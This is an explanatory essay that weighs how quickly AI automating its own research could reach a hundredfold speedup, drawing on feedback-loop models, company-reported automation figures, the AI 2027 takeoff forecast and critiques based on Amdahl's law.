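AI could improve faster and faster at the tasks that make up AI research while improving slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability *narrow* and the second *broad*. Speeding up a training program is a narrow ability, and narrow abilities are enough for AI research to keep speeding itself up. An AI could make its own training cheaper every week without getting better at running a hospital or selling insurance, if those abilities depended on data that cheaper training doesn't supply. The acceleration would then have little effect on the economy.

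They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future, especially in programming, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer. It could still spread to other fields if, for instance, an AI searching for better algorithms found one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help where data are scarce.

Acceleration can also be temporary if AI improves only some parts of AI research. If AI can improve only a process that takes half of the computing power for training, Amdahl's law limits the gain in training efficiency to a doubling. Some improvements also have inherent limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better programming can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI can improve another part of the research.

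### Loops through chips, money and other companies

AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. Better AI can help design chips, and it earns money that buys more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that these feedback loops can reinforce one another, so that growth accelerates even where no single loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone.

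Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software improvements by 0.8% and chip improvements by 0.3%, and that 1% better chips speed up chip improvements by 0.8% and software improvements by 0.3%. If only one of them improved, its progress would fade, because each 1% gain would speed up further gains by less than 1%. But when both get 1% better, improvements in each come 1.1% faster, so progress in both accelerates.

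In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, so the result is best read as a sign that the feedback loops in their model are strong. The result holds even if AI can't do some tasks, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

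*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that if companies share their improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even when no company's own feedback loop is strong enough to do this alone. Secrecy between rivals would weaken this effect.

The feedback loops through chips and money also depend on construction, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors rather than from revenue, so the loop through money could weaken if investors lost confidence, even while AI was improving.

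### What AI companies report

The most direct evidence on whether faster AI research speeds itself up comes from AI companies, which would benefit from a reputation for fast progress, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

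For the second figure, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals. OpenAI and Google describe AI as part of nearly all their technical work, but this is weak evidence of how much faster that work goes.

By Amdahl's law, having AI do 26% of research work would by itself make research at most about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. Lines of code are a worse guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, a 17-fold rise in lines of code came with only 30% more releases.

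More revealing tests compare AI with researchers on the same decisions. Anthropic compared researchers' choices about what to do next in past projects with Claude's choices at the same points. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These results are also self-reported, but they concern research judgment, which many people expected to be hardest for AI.

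AI still fails at some parts of AI research. Leading models usually beat people who get 8 to 40 hours to work on a problem with a clear score, such as making a program run faster. The models do much worse at finding out why a complicated experiment has gone wrong, and GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun found that AI was cheaper than people for small budgets but not for large ones. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, who worked on the study, compare AI research to picking apples. An AI quickly picks all the apples it can reach, and more hours of work then add very little until a better model can reach higher. If AI research as a whole works like this, running more copies of the same model would help only briefly.

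If AI is speeding up AI research enough to matter, models should also be improving faster. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, and it rose at close to that rate between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of 17 points. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, progress would be roughly this fast without any acceleration. Each year, using four to five times as much training compute should add nine or ten points, and tripling algorithmic efficiency should add about seven.

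If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index should have gained about seven more points a year, but it has not. Little public data exists on training compute since 2024, however, and if compute growth has slowed, faster algorithmic progress could be offsetting the slowdown. The index also lags behind the research, because a company has to find an improvement, train a model with it and release the model before the score can change. Most of the automation that Anthropic reports for 2026 is too recent to have had much effect on the index.

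## How long a hundredfold research speedup would take

No public data yet show AI research speeding itself up, so estimates of a hundredfold speedup depend on assumptions. Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how long research would take to reach that pace and how long a century's worth of research would then take. The results show which assumptions matter, but they are not forecasts.

### Reaching the pace by adding researchers

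Suppose research speeds up only because more AI researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.75, a hundredfold pace takes about 460 times the effort, so

years to a hundredfold pace = log(460) / log(yearly growth factor of effort)

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's projections, AI research effort grows roughly 25-fold a year in the aggressive case and fivefold in the conservative one. The table shows how long a hundredfold speedup would take in each case, counting from when AI does about as much research as all human researchers combined.

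| λ | Effort needed | Wait if effort grows 25-fold a year | Wait if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.75 | 460 times | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |

These waits are too short because the calculation ignores the rising difficulty of research. If β is 2.4, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for the whole economy, the pace of research levels off before it reaches a hundredfold speedup, at about 80 times the ordinary pace if effort grows 25-fold a year and about 40 times if effort grows fivefold.

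Technologies get harder to improve as they advance, so research effort would have to grow about 55-fold a year to sustain a hundredfold pace, more than twice as fast as in the aggressive case. This difficulty rises less steeply for AI software than for most technologies, so a hundredfold pace is more likely there than in technology as a whole.

### Reaching the pace through better AI

When AI does all the research on AI software, the pace is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A is the level of software. If the pace doubles, software improves twice as fast, so the pace itself rises by twice as large a percentage each month. That percentage also applies to a number twice as big, so the pace climbs four times as fast as before:

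rate of change of the pace = c × pace²

Starting from a pace of 1, this gives

pace = 1 / (1 − c × t)

where t is the number of years since AI took over the research. The constant c is larger if λ exceeds β by more, or if software is already improving quickly at the start.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 1.5 years, which implies that c is 0.6. At that value, it would be a hundred times as fast after 1.65 years, less than two months later.

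Their supplement gives almost the same answer. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three fields of AI research, and assumes that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times its initial pace after 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total, and a hundred times after 17 doublings, which take just under 19 months. The 1.65-year figure is a month longer only because Chan and colleagues rounded 17 months up to a year and a half.

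The last step is so short because research is already running ten times as fast when it begins. Going from 10 to 100 takes as many doublings as going from 1 to 10, but each happens ten times as fast, so 17 months of work takes about seven weeks. By the end, software doubles roughly every day and a half. The AI researchers would have to find, test and start using an improvement in that time, but training a leading model can take three months.

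The formula also gives an infinite pace after 1.67 years, so it must fail before then. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. The estimate of seven weeks is therefore much less believable than the estimate of a year and a half for the period before it.

The 19-month estimate depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is surprising, because one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, reaching the hundredfold pace takes 33 months.

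Research can also reach a high pace before much total progress has happened. With c at 0.6, AI software would take 1.65 years to reach a hundredfold pace, and in that time it would advance by only about 7.7 years' worth of ordinary progress, an average speedup of less than five.

### How long a century of research would take

Once research runs 100 times as fast, a century of it takes one year if everything speeds up. If a share w of the century consists of waits that keep their old length and have to follow one another, it takes

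calendar time = 100 years × (w + (1 − w) / 100)

| Share that can't be sped up | Everything else 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 10.9 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 5% | 14.5 years | 6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10% | 19 years | 10.9 years | 10.1 years |

If 1% of research time is waiting that AI doesn't shorten, that waiting doubles the total time when everything else is 100 times as fast, but adds little when everything else is 10 times as fast. If the share is 5%, making everything else 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 saves less than a year, about as much as shortening the waits by a fifth would.

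Drug trials that run at the same time therefore count only once towards the share. A century of research on ageing could contain decades of such waits, and a century of mathematics research almost none.

For most people, the time saved probably matters more than the exact speedup. With a hundredfold speedup, a century of research would take one year, saving 99. If a tenth of the work still had to proceed at its ordinary pace, it would take about eleven years, saving 89. Someone hoping for a cure would benefit greatly either way, but a government that has to write rules for new technologies would find eleven years far easier to manage than one.

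### The method behind *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone on a list to the next without AI help or more computing power. They then divide each estimate by how much they expect AI to speed up the research.

Their starting point is a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer and 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher. The scenario puts its arrival in March 2027. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the whole research job at least that well. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is far better than any human at AI research, and a *superintelligence* is far better than any human at every mental task.

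| From | To | Time for humans alone (median) | Speedup from AI | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5, rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence | 95 years | 250, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

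In the middle row, the speedup averages about 64, and 19 years divided by 64 is 0.3 years. The speedup passes 100 partway through that step. On these median figures, AI software research would reach 100 times its normal pace about seven months after the superhuman coder appears. The speedup applies only to AI software, not to fields such as batteries or medicine.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by assuming that progress gets harder. They suppose that ten years of research at the 2025 pace lead to an AI as good as a typical researcher at a top company, and that five more lead to one as good as the best. Those five years multiply total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next gap as twice as large, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If the earlier gap had taken ten years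 instead of five, the same method would give 60 years.

The speedups are also informal estimates. With the superhuman coder, coding is assumed to go about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Most of the fivefold gain comes from using computing power better. When coding takes almost no time, for example, a company can give all its chips to its most promising project without leaving them idle while the team writes code.

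For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with staff who work 30 times as fast but have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own thinking. Based on informal polls, they estimate that this shortage would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of its normal level, so the company would go about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by three, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. They then roughly halve the result, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and get about a 26-fold speedup. A different survey gave 24. Multiplying many separate gains gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

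The step from a 25-fold to a 250-fold speedup matters most for reaching a hundredfold pace, and it has the least evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best instead of the median. The median answer was about six times, roughly half of it (3.25 times) from better judgment about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume AI can improve on the best humans' judgment by that 3.25 factor twice over, which multiplies the speedup by about ten. People differ widely in research judgment, but nobody has measured how much better than the best human's it can get.

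The 80% range for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the range for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 to a million years. The forecast doesn't include uncertainty about the speedups. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take about 0.55 years and one year, instead of 0.3 years each.

### How the forecast has changed since

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though adding details makes any story less likely to come true. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. His median had moved somewhat later by publication, but most of the team still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year for the takeoff.

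The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new model predicts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In its next update, the project reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in them.

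These updates change when the fast period would begin, not how long it would take to reach a hundredfold pace. An automated coder is also a less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. If the automated coder arrived in mid-2028 and the seven months from the older forecast still held, the hundredfold pace would come in early 2029 at the soonest.

### A simulation with limits

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the feedback loop without milestones. They start from an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and run the simulation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

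| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from more researchers at once, as an exponent | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is λ multiplied by the importance of thinking compared with experimental compute, which they put at one half. It is far below the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

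Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8 times for the immediate speedup, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. Surveys of AI researchers suggested between 10 and 28 times. A simple formula gives about 15, which is a factor of 5.5 for thinking 30 times as fast multiplied by 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers.

They report how many years of AI progress would fit into a short period. A year of AI progress here includes the usual growth in computing power, which they credit with half of recent gains.

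| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Ten years of progress in four months is an average speedup of 30. They think averaging even that speedup over a full year would take a major change in how AI works. In their model, software improvements alone could not keep AI progress at a hundredfold pace for long, because that pace would use up 16 years of possible improvement in two months.

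With every input at its median, the pace hardly rises after the immediate jump. At first, each doubling of software takes only 3% to 4% less time than the one before, compared with 24% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily towards zero as software nears its limits. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible improvement, and progress then slows. Solving their equations with these values gives a peak of roughly ten times today's pace of software progress, so a hundredfold pace would require much more favourable inputs.

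The limits are the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate them by guessing how much less efficiently AI learns than a person does, and then how much better than a person any system could learn. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

They also tested whether retraining would change the results. In this version, developers use some of the improvements to shorten training runs, so progress accelerates more slowly but also slows down more gradually later. The chance of ten years of progress in one year stayed close to 20%.

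By their rough comparison, progress has about a 20% chance of being faster than in the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. Much of the difference comes from r, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4. They argue that new abilities matter more than efficiency gains, because some tasks are impossible for an older method no matter how much computing power it gets.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objects that AI can make research hundreds or thousands of times faster only if it speeds up practically every part of the work, including collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. He imagines 200 such activities, ten of which AI doesn't speed up. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can never go more than 100 times as fast. He adds that the AI 2027 forecast is a long series of guesses, each depending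 on the last, so it deserves less confidence than any single guess in it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection, which is that if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that part up, Amdahl's law says research can at most double in speed. They answered that if AI chose experiments that each taught researchers ten times as much, researchers would need only a tenth as many, and research could go much more than twice as fast. Newman replies that choosing better experiments gets around some bottlenecks but not all, and that AI is likely to learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to run them.

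Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at everything the research needs, and 30 times as fast, so even the activities AI is worst at would go 30 times as fast. If the slowest 1% of the work went 30 times as fast and the rest 1,000 times as fast, the research as a whole would go about 750 times as fast. Greenblatt concluded that any real limit would have to come from computing power, not from tasks that AI can't do.

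Newman largely accepted this. He still doubted whether people without AI help could get from a superhuman coder to such a complete researcher in the 1.5 to 10 years the forecast allows. This moves the disagreement from the speedups to the difficulty of the milestones and makes the date of full automation more important. One of the forecasters thought the analysis already took bottlenecks into account, but stressed how uncertain it was. Greenblatt expected a somewhat slower takeoff than in *AI 2027* because he thought its speedups were too high, though he also thought its estimates of how long humans would take without AI were somewhat too long.

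His answer to Newman applies to tasks but not to time spent waiting. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast doesn't make a three-month training run finish in three days. Another commenter pointed out that large training runs need technicians to replace failed chips and cables. If such waits make up 1% of the total time and nobody finds a way around them, Newman's limit of a 100-fold speedup still applies.

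### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the same question by imagining companies that have different amounts of time but the same total amount of computing, equal to ten million top-end chips running for a year.

An ordinary company has ten million chips and one year. The slow company has 500 million chips, one week, and fewer researchers. The automated company has 200,000 chips, 50 years, and 50 times as many researchers as the ordinary one. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them and their chips seem 50 times scarcer.

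Most people would expect the slow company to invent far fewer algorithms than the ordinary one, despite having as much computing in total. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect the automated company to invent far more than the ordinary one. Anyone who thinks only computing power matters has to accept that the slow company would do about as well in its single week as the ordinary one.

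Critics replied that the two comparisons aren't symmetrical, because the slow company has two problems with no counterpart that would help the automated company. The slow company might fail because nobody has learned to work that way, and today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. It also couldn't finish a training run 50 times sooner by using 50 times as many chips, because the chips have to exchange data.

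Another objection was that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. One commenter who accepted the overall argument therefore expected a speedup closer to tenfold than twentyfold. A defender answered that even with a pessimistic λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers would make research about five times as fast, and the AI researchers would also think 50 times as fast.

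The thought experiment can reveal inconsistent beliefs, but not which belief is right. If progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to full size, 50 years of thinking with the same total computing power may add little. Someone who believes this should also expect the slow company to do fairly well, provided it can run its experiments in a week.

### Which assumptions change the answer most

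The table shows how long AI software progress would take to become a hundred times faster if one or two inputs to Chan and colleagues' calculation were different. Every row keeps the calculation's assumptions that AI does all the research, that computing power never runs short and that software can improve without limit.

| Assumption | Time to a hundredfold pace |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' figures (r about 1.4) | 19 months |
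| r of 1.2, same λ | 30 months |
| λ of 0.75, same r | 33 months |
| λ of 0.75 and r of 1.2 | 54 months |
| First doubling takes 8 months instead of 4.5 | 33 months |
| Research jumps to eight times its old pace on the first day | 2 months |
| r of 1 or less, no jump | Never |

For AI software, the most important factor is whether r is above 1, because that can determine whether a hundredfold speedup takes a couple of years or never happens. The second most important is the size of the first jump in research speed. If research jumped to eight times its old pace, it would get through the slow early part of the acceleration in a fraction of the time. Nobody can measure that jump until AI does all the research, and Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32 reflects how little is known about it.

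The limits of software matter almost as much, because they determine whether research ever speeds up a hundredfold and, if it does, whether that pace lasts long enough to produce much progress.

The time needed to do a century of research outside AI depends more on how much of that century is spent waiting than on any of these factors. If waiting takes up 5% of it, halving the waits saves about two and a half years, while reaching a hundredfold pace in two years instead of four saves two. Halving the waits requires better simulators, faster trials or quicker construction, and adding more AI researchers won't provide these unless someone builds and tests them.
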